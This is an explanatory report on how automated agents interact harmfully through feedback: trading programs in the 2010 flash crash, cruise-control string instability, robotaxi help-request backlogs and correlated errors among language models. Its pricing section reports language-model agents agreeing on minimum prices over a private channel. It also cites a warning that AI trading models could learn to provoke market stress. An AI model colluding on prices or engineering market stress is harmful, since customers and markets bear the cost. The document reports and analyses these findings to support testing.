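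### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash that autumn. An edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives the following sequence in New York time.

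Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 2.5%. The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

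High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Over the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over 33% of total volume. The mutual fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the E-mini lost about 3% in four minutes.

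By then too few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. Waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover.

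The program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before then, so it must have sold about 40,000 afterwards, and it finished at about 2:51 while prices were rising rapidly. That is roughly 7,000 a minute during the recovery, compared with 2,700 a minute during the fall. The program's selling speed alone can't explain the crash, because it sold fastest when buyers had returned and the market could absorb its sales.

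A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45. Many of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell had set their systems to pause after a large price move so that people could check what was happening. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, and a firm that tested its own pause would have found that it worked, because one firm's absence would barely have affected the market. But many paused together, and a significant number then withdrew completely. Some sell orders could be filled only at stub quotes, token prices that firms post because they have to quote something. A few trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, later agreed to cancel them.

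CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, played down the importance of the sale. It noted that 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of that day's volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. But this compares the sale with volume, the same misleading measure the program relied on. The sale looks much bigger compared with long-term buying. During the 13 minutes of the fall, long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and long-term buyers bought about 50,000. Subtracting the program's 35,000 would leave sales smaller than purchases, though some of the buyers probably came only because the price had dropped.

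### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), used CFTC records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. From more than 15,000 accounts, they selected those that bought and sold throughout the first three days without building up large holdings. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

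They then tested whether either group behaved differently in the crash, using this equation for each second t:

Δy_t = α + φΔy_{t−1} + δy_{t−1} + Σ β_i Δp_{t−i} + ε_t, with i running from 0 to 20

Here y is the number of contracts the group holds, Δ means the change since the previous second, p is the price in the smallest steps the exchange allows, α is a constant, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The βs describe how the group's buying relates to price changes over roughly the latest 20 seconds, while φ and δ describe how it depends on what the group has just bought and what it already holds. If the group changes its behaviour, these coefficients should change too.

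Only one of the coefficients for the high-frequency traders changed significantly while prices were falling, and a test of all of them together found no clear difference. Several of the coefficients for the market makers changed. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and that the total never passed 6,000 even with the market makers included.

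Kyle concluded from this, in slides titled *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. But they slowed the fall at first by buying, then made it worse by selling what they had bought. By passing contracts around, they also raised the volume and so sped up the 9% program, which probably pushed the price down further. "They didn't cause it" and "they made it worse" are both defensible, though much of the public argument about these traders has treated them as incompatible.

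This is a problem for anyone who tests trading programs. The high-frequency programs traded during the fall much as they had on the three days before, so monitoring for unusual behaviour would have detected little. Their ordinary behaviour became harmful because of how another firm's program was using the volume figures.

The finding rests on 16 accounts and one crash, and failing to detect a change within 13 minutes doesn't prove there wasn't one. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no conclusions about cause from the equation, since holdings and prices affect each other. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the paper, so the two are not independent. Other researchers disagree about how the mutual fund's program sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program never placed orders that would trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its sell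 orders were of that kind.

### Funds with the same holdings

In August 2007, a feedback loop ran for days rather than minutes. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, studied hedge funds that use computer models to buy shares they expect to do well and bet against shares they expect to do badly. When the whole market falls, gains on the bets against shares should roughly cancel losses on the shares the funds own. Some of the most successful of these funds had unprecedented losses in the week of 6 August. The heavy losses began on the 7th and 8th, when the S&P 500 rose.

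Khandani and Lo suspect that a large fund or a bank's trading desk quickly closed its positions, perhaps because it needed cash after losses on mortgage debt. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had bet against pushed their prices up. Any other fund with similar positions lost money on both, and many cut their own positions in response, which moved prices further in the same directions.

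Borrowing strengthens this loop. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and has borrowed enough to hold $800 million of shares. If the shares fall 2%, the fund loses $16 million, which leaves it with $84 million of its own and shares worth $784 million. If its lender limits its holdings to eight times its own money, it can keep only $672 million of shares and has to sell $112 million. The 2% fall has made it sell 14% of its shares, and its sales push the price down for the next fund.

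The funds would not disclose their trades, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better:

w_i = −(R_i − R_m) / N

where w_i is the share of the portfolio in stock i, R_i is yesterday's return on that stock, R_m is the average return and N is the number of stocks. A negative w_i is a bet against the stock. Without any borrowing, the strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August. In 2006, the standard deviation of its daily returns had been 0.52%. On Friday the 10th, it gained 5.92%, so it ended the week down only 0.43%. The rebound fits the idea of forced sales, because nothing lasting seemed to have happened to the companies themselves. Funds that had cut their positions during the week missed part of it.

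Testing against an earlier crisis would have made the strategy look safer than it was. In August 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered extreme losses, Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. By 2007, far more money followed such strategies, and few managers knew how crowded the field had become. Rothman, an analyst whose work Khandani and Lo cite, wrote that the funds' risk models had not allowed for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

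Khandani and Lo drew on about 805 million share trades for a later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* They traced the selling to a 45-minute burst on 1 August and another on the morning of the 6th. They also inferred that firms which normally smooth out prices began withdrawing money from the market on the 8th. Both papers describe their explanation as tentative, because all the evidence is indirect. In 2007 they had written that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but they later came to think that even the funds involved may not have understood what was going on around them. A fund can list its own holdings for an interaction map, but it can't see how many others hold the same shares.

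### When fast traders steady prices

These two episodes were extreme, and on most days fast traders seem to help. In a 2018 study, Brogaard and colleagues examined the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price moves. On average, high-frequency traders traded against these moves, which steadies prices. But when several shares moved sharply together, the traders switched to trading in the direction of the move.

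A contract doesn't necessarily prevent this. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, studied 37 large French shares on the Paris exchange in 2013. Some electronic traders there had agreed to post offers to buy and sell throughout the day in return for lower fees. They kept buying when a single share fell sharply, but when several fell together they sold, and slower traders bought instead. They could sell with little risk of a penalty because the contract required them to have offers in the market 95% of the time, but to match the best price for only a small part of that time. It also gave them no extra reward for staying during a crisis.

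The result also depends on what researchers measure. Laly's *HFTs and Flash Events* found that high-frequency traders worsened crashes lasting 1.5 seconds, judged by the balance of their buying and selling. A regression on the same events suggested that they placed less demand on the available orders on average, though more in small companies' shares.

Someone building a simulated market therefore has to decide how the stand-in traders behave when prices fall. If they always buy, the simulation will be fairly realistic when a single share is in trouble, but much too reassuring when the whole market falls. A cautious tester would run both cases and have the stand-ins sell when the whole market falls.

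### What a firm has to test

The European Union requires tests before a trading program goes live. Under its Delegated Regulation 2017/589, in force since January 2018, a firm must:

- Test the program in an environment separate from the live market, and check that it does nothing unintended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and still works in stressed markets.
- Check that the program communicates correctly with the exchange's systems.
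- Have someone chosen by senior management approve the release.
- Set limits in advance on what the program can do at first, such as the number and value of its orders.
- Repeat a stress test every year, with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

These rules work well for catching faults inside one firm, such as the bad software release that nearly destroyed the American firm Knight Capital in 2012. They are weaker against feedback. The annual stress test checks whether a firm's systems can handle a busy day, and the 9% program handled one very well. If a tester doubled the volume, the program would sell twice as many contracts, hit its target exactly and pass.

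The requirement not to contribute to disorderly trading comes closer, but somebody has to turn it into a statement that a test can refute. For the 9% program, that statement could be: "If volume triples while waiting buy orders halve, the program sells no more contracts per minute than before." The program would fail this test, which the firm can run without its competitors' cooperation. The firm could fix the program by capping sales per minute or tying them to waiting buy orders as well as volume.

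There are other questions that no single firm can answer. Suppose twenty firms each have a program that sells after a 3% fall, and each program's sales lower the price by another 0.2%. Each firm tests its program alone, sees a total fall of 3.2%, and approves the program. When all twenty sell, the fall reaches 7%. A firm could simulate this if it knew about the other nineteen programs, but their owners have good reason to keep their strategies secret. An exchange can see every order placed on it, but not a program's rules or what its owner holds elsewhere.

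AI may make testing even harder. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. A firm would then have to test for harm that serves the model's goal, and a test designed to catch accidents could easily miss it.

### Rivals that stop competing

Feedback through prices can also weaken competition, because rival pricing agents may learn to collude. The owner of such an agent may not want to check for this, since the agent would look very profitable.

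Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs can learn to collude without any communication. Their programs set prices in a simulated market and learned by trial and error which prices brought the most profit. The researchers measured collusion as

Δ = (π − π_C) / (π_M − π_C)

where π is the average profit the programs earned, π_C the profit under full competition, and π_M the profit if they acted as one monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. The programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9.

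High profits might only have meant that the programs were bad at competing. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to the high price over the following rounds. This retaliation made cheating unprofitable, which is also how human cartels deter it. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it was reasonable in 2020 to doubt that it would happen in a real market.

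Language-model agents need far less time to coordinate prices. In August 2026, Anthropic reported pricing games in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

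Evidence of collusion comes from how far prices stay above cost and whether they return to that level after a forced cut. Matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with identical costs would also end up with identical prices if competition drove them all down to cost. Anthropic described the result as collusion, and the agents' behaviour with a private channel leaves little doubt that they were willing to collude. Agents built on different models, with different costs and instructions, may find it harder to settle on one price.

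The retailer can use both of Calvano and colleagues' measures. Since it can't borrow its rival's agent, it can build several stand-ins on different models and let its own agent trade against each of them. Suppose each shop would earn £10,000 a week under full competition and £18,000 under a monopoly, and they earn an average of £16,000 when the agents trade together. Then Δ is 0.75, which is suspiciously high. The retailer then forces the stand-in to cut its price for one round. If the retailer's agent retaliates and then returns to the old price once the stand-in does, it has probably learned to collude.

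Preventing this is harder than detecting it. Blocking private messages stops agents from making explicit agreements, but shops have to show customers their prices, so rival agents can read them too. The retailer could stop its own agent from reading rivals' prices, but then the agent wouldn't know when a rival had undercut it.

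## Testing for feedback on the road: automated driving

Carmakers can buy their rivals' products and test them together, which trading firms can't do. Many new cars have adaptive cruise control (ACC), which measures the distance and speed of the car ahead, typically with radar, and brakes or accelerates to keep a gap the driver has chosen. The driver has to watch the road but doesn't approve each change of speed, so ACC is a simple agent. Most ACC cars don't send each other messages. Each reacts to the car in front, and the car behind then reacts to that reaction.

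### A dip that grows along the line

Suppose a car briefly slows by 2 km/h, and every car behind it slows by 10% more than the one ahead. The second car slows by 2.2 km/h, which its passengers won't notice. For the nth car behind the first, the dip in speed is

d_n = d_0 × gⁿ

where d_0 is the first car's dip and g is the amplification per car, here 1.1. The 20th car behind slows by 2 × 1.1²⁰, or about 13 km/h. For the 40th car the formula gives about 90 km/h, which in slower traffic means that the car stops. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if dips don't grow along it, so g must be at most 1.

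Testing one pair of these cars would reveal the problem if the tester compared the two dips, because 2.2 is more than 2, but the cars would pass if the tester checked only that the second car kept a safe distance.

Designers can also check for string stability on paper. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, describe a car's response to small disturbances as

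acceleration = a × s + b × v + c × u

Here s is how far the gap exceeds its steady value, v is how far the car's own speed exceeds the steady speed, and u is the same for the car ahead. A single car behind a steady leader settles down if a > 0 and b < 0. A long line of cars is string stable only if, in addition,

b² − c² ≥ 2a

In the simplest case, the car does not use the leader's speed (c = 0), tries to stay T seconds behind, and takes about τ seconds to adjust its own speed. The condition then becomes T ≥ 2τ. A car with T = 1.5 and τ = 1 settles behind a steady leader, but a line of such cars amplifies small dips in speed.

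Orders can grow along a supply chain in the same way. Suppose the fictional retailer's reordering agent is a little cautious about running out, so it responds to a 10% rise in sales with a 15% rise in orders. If the wholesaler's and manufacturer's agents are equally cautious and multiply the increases they see by the same factor, the manufacturer orders about 34% more cloth.

### Testing commercial cruise control

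Early simulations suggested that adaptive cruise control (ACC) would greatly improve traffic. In a 2001 simulation, congestion almost disappeared when 20% of cars had a suitable system. Real systems also have to cope with delays, slopes and wind, and carmakers don't publish the rules their systems follow, so researchers had to test real cars.

For *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a leader that changed speed on a fixed schedule. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's responses and found that none of the cars was string stable at either its shortest or its longest following distance.

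One car's fitted values show how this happens. At its shortest following distance, a is 0.052, b is about −0.381 and c is 0.338. The car settles down behind a steady leader because a is positive and b is negative. But b² − c² is only about 0.031, far below the 0.104 that string stability requires. To meet that requirement with all else unchanged, the car would need to follow about 2.5 seconds behind instead of 0.8. Even that calculation ignores its sensor delay of nearly a second.

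Gunter and colleagues then put seven cars of this model in a line behind a leader. When the leader slowed from 50 mph to 44, each car braked harder than the one before. The 6 mph dip grew by an average of about 23% per car, reaching 25 mph. The last car fell below the lowest speed at which its ACC works, so the driver had to take over.

The model fitted to pairs of cars had predicted that the last car would slow only to just under 34 mph. It correctly predicted that the dip in speed would grow but underestimated how quickly. A pair test can therefore refute the assumption that a line is stable, but a tester who needs to know how severe the slowdown gets should test the whole line.

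*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a mixed line of ten cars from seven brands, held in October 2019 at a test ground in Hungary. The cars drove at 30 to 60 km/h, and their order changed between runs. On a nearly flat circular track, a robot car led the line and braked on command. With short gaps between cars, the drop in speed more than doubled from the second car to the last. With medium gaps it stayed about the same, and with long gaps it nearly halved.

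The second track had hills and bends, and the lead car held a constant speed. Slopes and curves still caused the cars behind it to slow down, and these dips in speed grew even with long gaps. In one run with short gaps, the first car slowed only to 26 km/h but the last slowed to almost 10. The researchers, who were riding in the cars, weren't confident that even expert drivers could have avoided a crash if the leader had braked harder. A manufacturer that tested only on the flat track could have concluded that long gaps solve the problem.

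Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry per hour. Only the short-gap lines carried about 2,000 cars an hour, roughly what human drivers manage. But when the leader slowed from 40 to 20 km/h, flow was lower during the recovery than during the slowdown, by 407 cars an hour with short gaps, 106 with medium gaps and 4 with long gaps. After a large dip in speed, the short-gap line carried about as much traffic as the medium-gap line.

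Gunter and colleagues left open whether ACC was worse than human drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues' tests on the hilly track partly answer this. Cars following under ACC with short gaps used on average 24% to 29% more energy than the leader, compared with 11% to 17% more when people drove. But the people had radio warnings of trouble ahead, which probably helped them do better than ordinary drivers would.

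Korbmacher and colleagues reviewed the research in 2025 and concluded that commercial ACC still isn't string stable, because manufacturers make their systems slow to respond in order to keep the ride smooth and comfortable. The review also covers a test of seven cars on almost 500 km of public road, in which lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. The cars that Gunter and Ciuffo tested date from 2016 to 2019, so some newer models may do better.

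Communication between cars can fix this. In a test of four cars that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, dips grew with ordinary ACC but not when the cars communicated. Widespread adoption would need new rules and equipment. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, propose that each car use its radar to watch two cars ahead, as attentive drivers do. They found this is enough for string stability in a wide range of scenarios, without communication.

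When Ciuffo and colleagues wrote, regulators treated ACC as a comfort feature that the driver supervises, so carmakers didn't have to test its effect on traffic. A 2020 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping required safety tests and a minimum gap, but no test of string stability. The minimum gap was close to what the cars in Hungary already kept. Ciuffo and colleagues recommended requiring string stability. A manufacturer could write it as a guarantee: "When the car ahead slows, this car's speed will fall by no more than the other's." Anyone with two cars, a hill and accurate speed measurements could test this.

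### Cars that smooth traffic for others

The same chain of reactions can also calm traffic. In an earlier experiment, 22 cars started evenly spaced at the same speed on a circular track 260 metres long, and stop-and-go waves soon appeared. On a circle, a dip in speed eventually returns to the car that started it, which closes the feedback loop. When software drove one of the cars, it removed the waves.

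In November 2022, a group of American universities called CIRCLES tried this on a real motorway, sending 100 specially controlled cars onto Interstate 24 near Nashville during five morning rush hours. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes the site, where almost 300 roadside cameras recorded the traffic. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, a central program sent the cars speed targets over the mobile network, and a controller in each car overrode its normal adaptive cruise control.

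Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report on one of the 100 cars. Its controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest:

a = min(a_safe, a_target, a_MPC)

The first avoids a collision even if the car ahead brakes to a stop. The second moves the car towards the speed that traffic would hold without waves. The third predicts what the car ahead will do, so the controlled car can respond as little and as gently as possible.

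The researchers measured the effect by comparing traffic in front of the controlled car with traffic behind it. This design is useful for an agent among strangers because the cars in front continue much as they would have anyway, which makes them a baseline. Over the 1.4 km behind the car, the variance of speed was 50% lower than in front. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and waves began to reappear at about 600 metres.

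That is a large effect for one car, but it comes from one hour on one road. If each car and its gap take up about 20 metres, 600 metres of one lane holds 30 cars, so about one car in 30 might need to be controlled to keep the lane's traffic smooth. Hayat and colleagues expected the controlled cars to make up 1% to 3% of traffic, while Vanderbilt University's project summary, *CIRCLES*, puts the share at about 5%.

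The fuel saving is less certain than the smoothing. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's work, puts the saving around the controlled cars at 15% to 20%. Vanderbilt University reports that fuel use fell but gives no figure. The results from Hungary make a saving plausible. When one or two cars in the middle of a short-gap line switched to long gaps, they used 4% to 18% less energy, and the cars behind them used 8% to 23% less.

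### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so some of them send requests for help to people in a remote office. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), which runs robotaxis there, described in a filing to the California regulator what its cars did during the power cut.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars were in the affected area at some point. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the dark lights. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 and told the cars to park or return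 to base.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not continue without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to collect the rest. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops were caused by congestion or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark traffic lights. It had argued earlier that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help.

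The 96% figure is a poor measure of the effect on traffic, because a car that blocks a junction for twenty minutes and then drives on counts as a success. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. At a hearing in March 2026, the head of the city's emergency department complained that its responders were becoming roadside assistance for robotaxis.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose a robotaxi company normally gets five requests a minute and has ten people to answer them, each taking one minute per request. They can handle at most ten requests a minute, twice the usual number. If a power cut raises requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait half an hour. Even if requests then fall back to normal, the queue shrinks by only five cars a minute and takes an hour to clear.

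In practice the queue would grow more slowly once much of the fleet was stuck, since a waiting car doesn't send another request. But a stopped car can block others, which may then need help too.

If the cars asked for unrelated reasons, 30 requests would almost never arrive in the same minute. The plan fails because one event gives all of them the same reason to ask, just as similar language-model agents can flood a queue together. Testing one car would not reveal the problem, because asking and waiting is cautious behavior for a single car. The company should instead test a statement such as "If a third of the city's traffic lights go dark at 5 p.m., no car waits more than 30 seconds for an answer." It can do this in simulation or by sending its office 30 practice requests a minute.

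Shortly after the power cut, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The assumption that people could answer every request was reasonable for a small fleet, and no change to the software was needed to make it false.

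Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which tells cars there why the lights are off and reduces their requests for help. Marking the area is better than hiring more people, since in the invented example 30 people would sit mostly idle on ordinary days. But it deals only with power cuts, and a flood or a large protest could also make many cars request help at once, so the company should test several causes.

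### Robotaxis that block robotaxis

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, noticed that pictures of the power cut also showed some robotaxis blocking others. Smith suggested that clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first. That is hard to do if the company treats every car as independent.

Suppose five robotaxis are stopped in a row at a dark junction. If the office answers the car at the back first, it spends a minute and no car moves. The office needs to know which car is at the front, and a single car's request may not reveal that. Smith also speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral. Waymo later confirmed a backlog, but not that poor sorting had made it worse.

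Robotaxis can block each other without a power cut or queue. In December 2025, a video showed three Waymo cars stuck on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco. According to InsideEVs' *‘Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!’*, two had touched, and the third had stopped facing the other way. None appeared to have passengers. In a second video, someone who looked like a technician moved one car, and another could then start driving.

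The video doesn't show what each car was waiting for. Contact alone can make a Waymo car stop until remote staff have checked it, so the first two may have stopped for that reason rather than to let each other pass. But the third seems to have been caught in a deadlock. Human drivers usually resolve a deadlock when one of them reverses or waves. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems coordinate which plane climbs and which descends, but two cars with the same cautious rules may both wait.

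A test in which people drive all the other vehicles would rarely reveal this, because a human driver would give way. The company should put several copies of its own car in a simulated narrow street, start them from many different positions, and count the runs in which no car has moved for two minutes. The test also needs runs in which two cars have already touched.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, adds that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, and that Beijing suspended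 new permits for driverless cars a few weeks later.

Police initially attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" and said they were still investigating. That description would fit a fault in a central server, a bad software update or a lost network connection. Five weeks after the stoppage, Gioino could describe the cause only as a glitch. The Next Web treats the event as proof that cars that share central systems fail in the same way at the same time, which may well be right, but the police finding doesn't establish it.

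The cars that stopped in Wuhan were scattered across the city, so they probably didn't stop one another by getting in the way. The stoppage looks more like a shared fault than a feedback loop. As with agents that share a language model, an operator can test for shared faults by cutting off each shared service in turn, and check whether every car reaches a safe place to stop. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan. If they all depended on the service that failed, it would help to know whether the cars that weren't affected were parked or, if they kept driving, why they could.

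### Publishing what a car assumes about others

Every driving system makes assumptions about other road users. The safety part of Hayat and colleagues' controller contains a clear example. Leaving out reaction time, a car can stop without hitting the one ahead if

h ≥ s₀ + v²/(2B) − u²/(2L)

where h is the gap, s₀ is a fixed safety margin, v is the car's speed and B is the hardest it can brake. For the car ahead, u is its speed and L is the hardest it can brake. The developer knows B but has to assume L.

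Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the following car can brake at 6 m/s², so it stops in 52 metres. If the developer assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than that, the safety margin alone is enough. But if the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 39 metres, and the follower needs 13 metres more than the developer allowed.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, makes assumptions like L public. It lists the minimum assumptions that developers must make about other road users in common situations, such as how hard a vehicle ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. It leaves the numbers to developers and regulators. But once a developer has to state a value for L, the assumption becomes a rely condition that anyone can refute by finding a car that brakes harder.

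The standard treats other automated cars like any other vehicle. Its assumptions describe how a road user might move, regardless of who or what is driving. They cover a sudden stop by a robotaxi ahead, but not problems that arise because many cars follow similar rules. A car could respect every assumption on the list and still brake 10% harder than the car ahead, request help at the same moment as 300 others, or wait forever for another car running the same software to move. Developers would have to add those cases themselves, for instance by assuming that a stopped car ahead may be waiting for help from the same remote office.

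## Testing what happens when similar agents act alike

Plans for deploying many agents seldom state their assumption that the agents' choices and errors are independent, meaning that what one agent chooses or gets wrong gives no clue to what another will do. This assumption failed when robotaxis all asked for help during one power cut, and when funds all sold the same shares in August 2007. Agents that run on the same language model with similar instructions are also unlikely to be independent.

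Capacity planning depends on it. Suppose 100 agents share a service, and each sends a request in 10% of minutes, so 10 requests arrive in an average minute. If the agents act independently, more than 20 arrive in only about one minute in 1,200, and room for 20 looks generous. If they all act together, 100 requests arrive in one minute out of ten. The variance of the number of requests is

N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

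where N is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of sending a request, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that always act together. Even a ρ of 0.2 makes the variance here about 21 times as large.

Majority voting also depends on agents making independent errors. Suppose the fictional retailer has three language-model agents vote on each large refund, and each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. If they always err together, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, so the retailer pays for two extra agents without reducing errors.

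The same goes for one agent checking another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of invalid claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the refunds agent accepts 10% of invalid claims and its checker accepts 5%, then 0.5% get through both when their errors are independent. If the refunds agent also accepts every invalid claim that the checker accepts, 5% get through, ten times as many.

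### Making the same choice

In an early version of the game-building experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work in the code repository, and 18 chose the name "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to build something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which simulates light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

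Agents that use the same tactic can cause more trouble than agents that share a name, because they can jam a system. Anthropic also had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. Many of those requests were presumably repeats, so the ratio exaggerates how many jobs failed. Still, such frequent requests make sense only when an agent has the queue to itself.

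Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than this, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models, but it still expects many agents facing the same situation to act more alike than people would. There is less reason to expect such variation within one company, where agents often share a model and standard instructions.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave agents and people the same game. Each round, N commuters choose between two identical roads, and a road with n commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split takes everyone 60 minutes, and choosing by coin toss would average 60.8 minutes. Fifty agents running on a small GPT model, told each day which road had been emptier the day before, averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers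 would probably switch to that road. About 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. An agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but few did, even after 100 rounds.

Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it, which probably kept traffic balanced across the roads. The warning lengthened trips by about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash agents, while agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default settings crowded one road even without the warning. Every prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to try to outguess one another.

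In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents share a resource with room for one or two. Smaller models overloaded it in 54% of rounds and larger ones in 73%, though the two sets of runs differed in other ways. Choosing at random, at a rate matched to the capacity, would have done better than most of the agents' reasoning, overloading the resource in 26% to 31% of rounds. Agents can all follow the same random rule and still produce a predictable load, but they act together when they draw the same conclusion from the same history.

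Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of copies of one model that had to choose at the same time without communicating. Most models did fairly well when the game rewarded identical choices. When it rewarded different choices, several open-weight models (those anyone can download) came close to the worst possible score. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in both kinds of game, so copies of a model can learn to take different roles, at least in pairs.

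### Making the same mistake

A random delay can spread out requests, but it can't help when three reviewers all misread the same receipt. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 of them, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would produce a match 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

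Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so agreement above chance doesn't prove that models reason alike. But when reviewers vote, a shared mistake affects the result in the same way whatever its cause. Waiting for better models may not help, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

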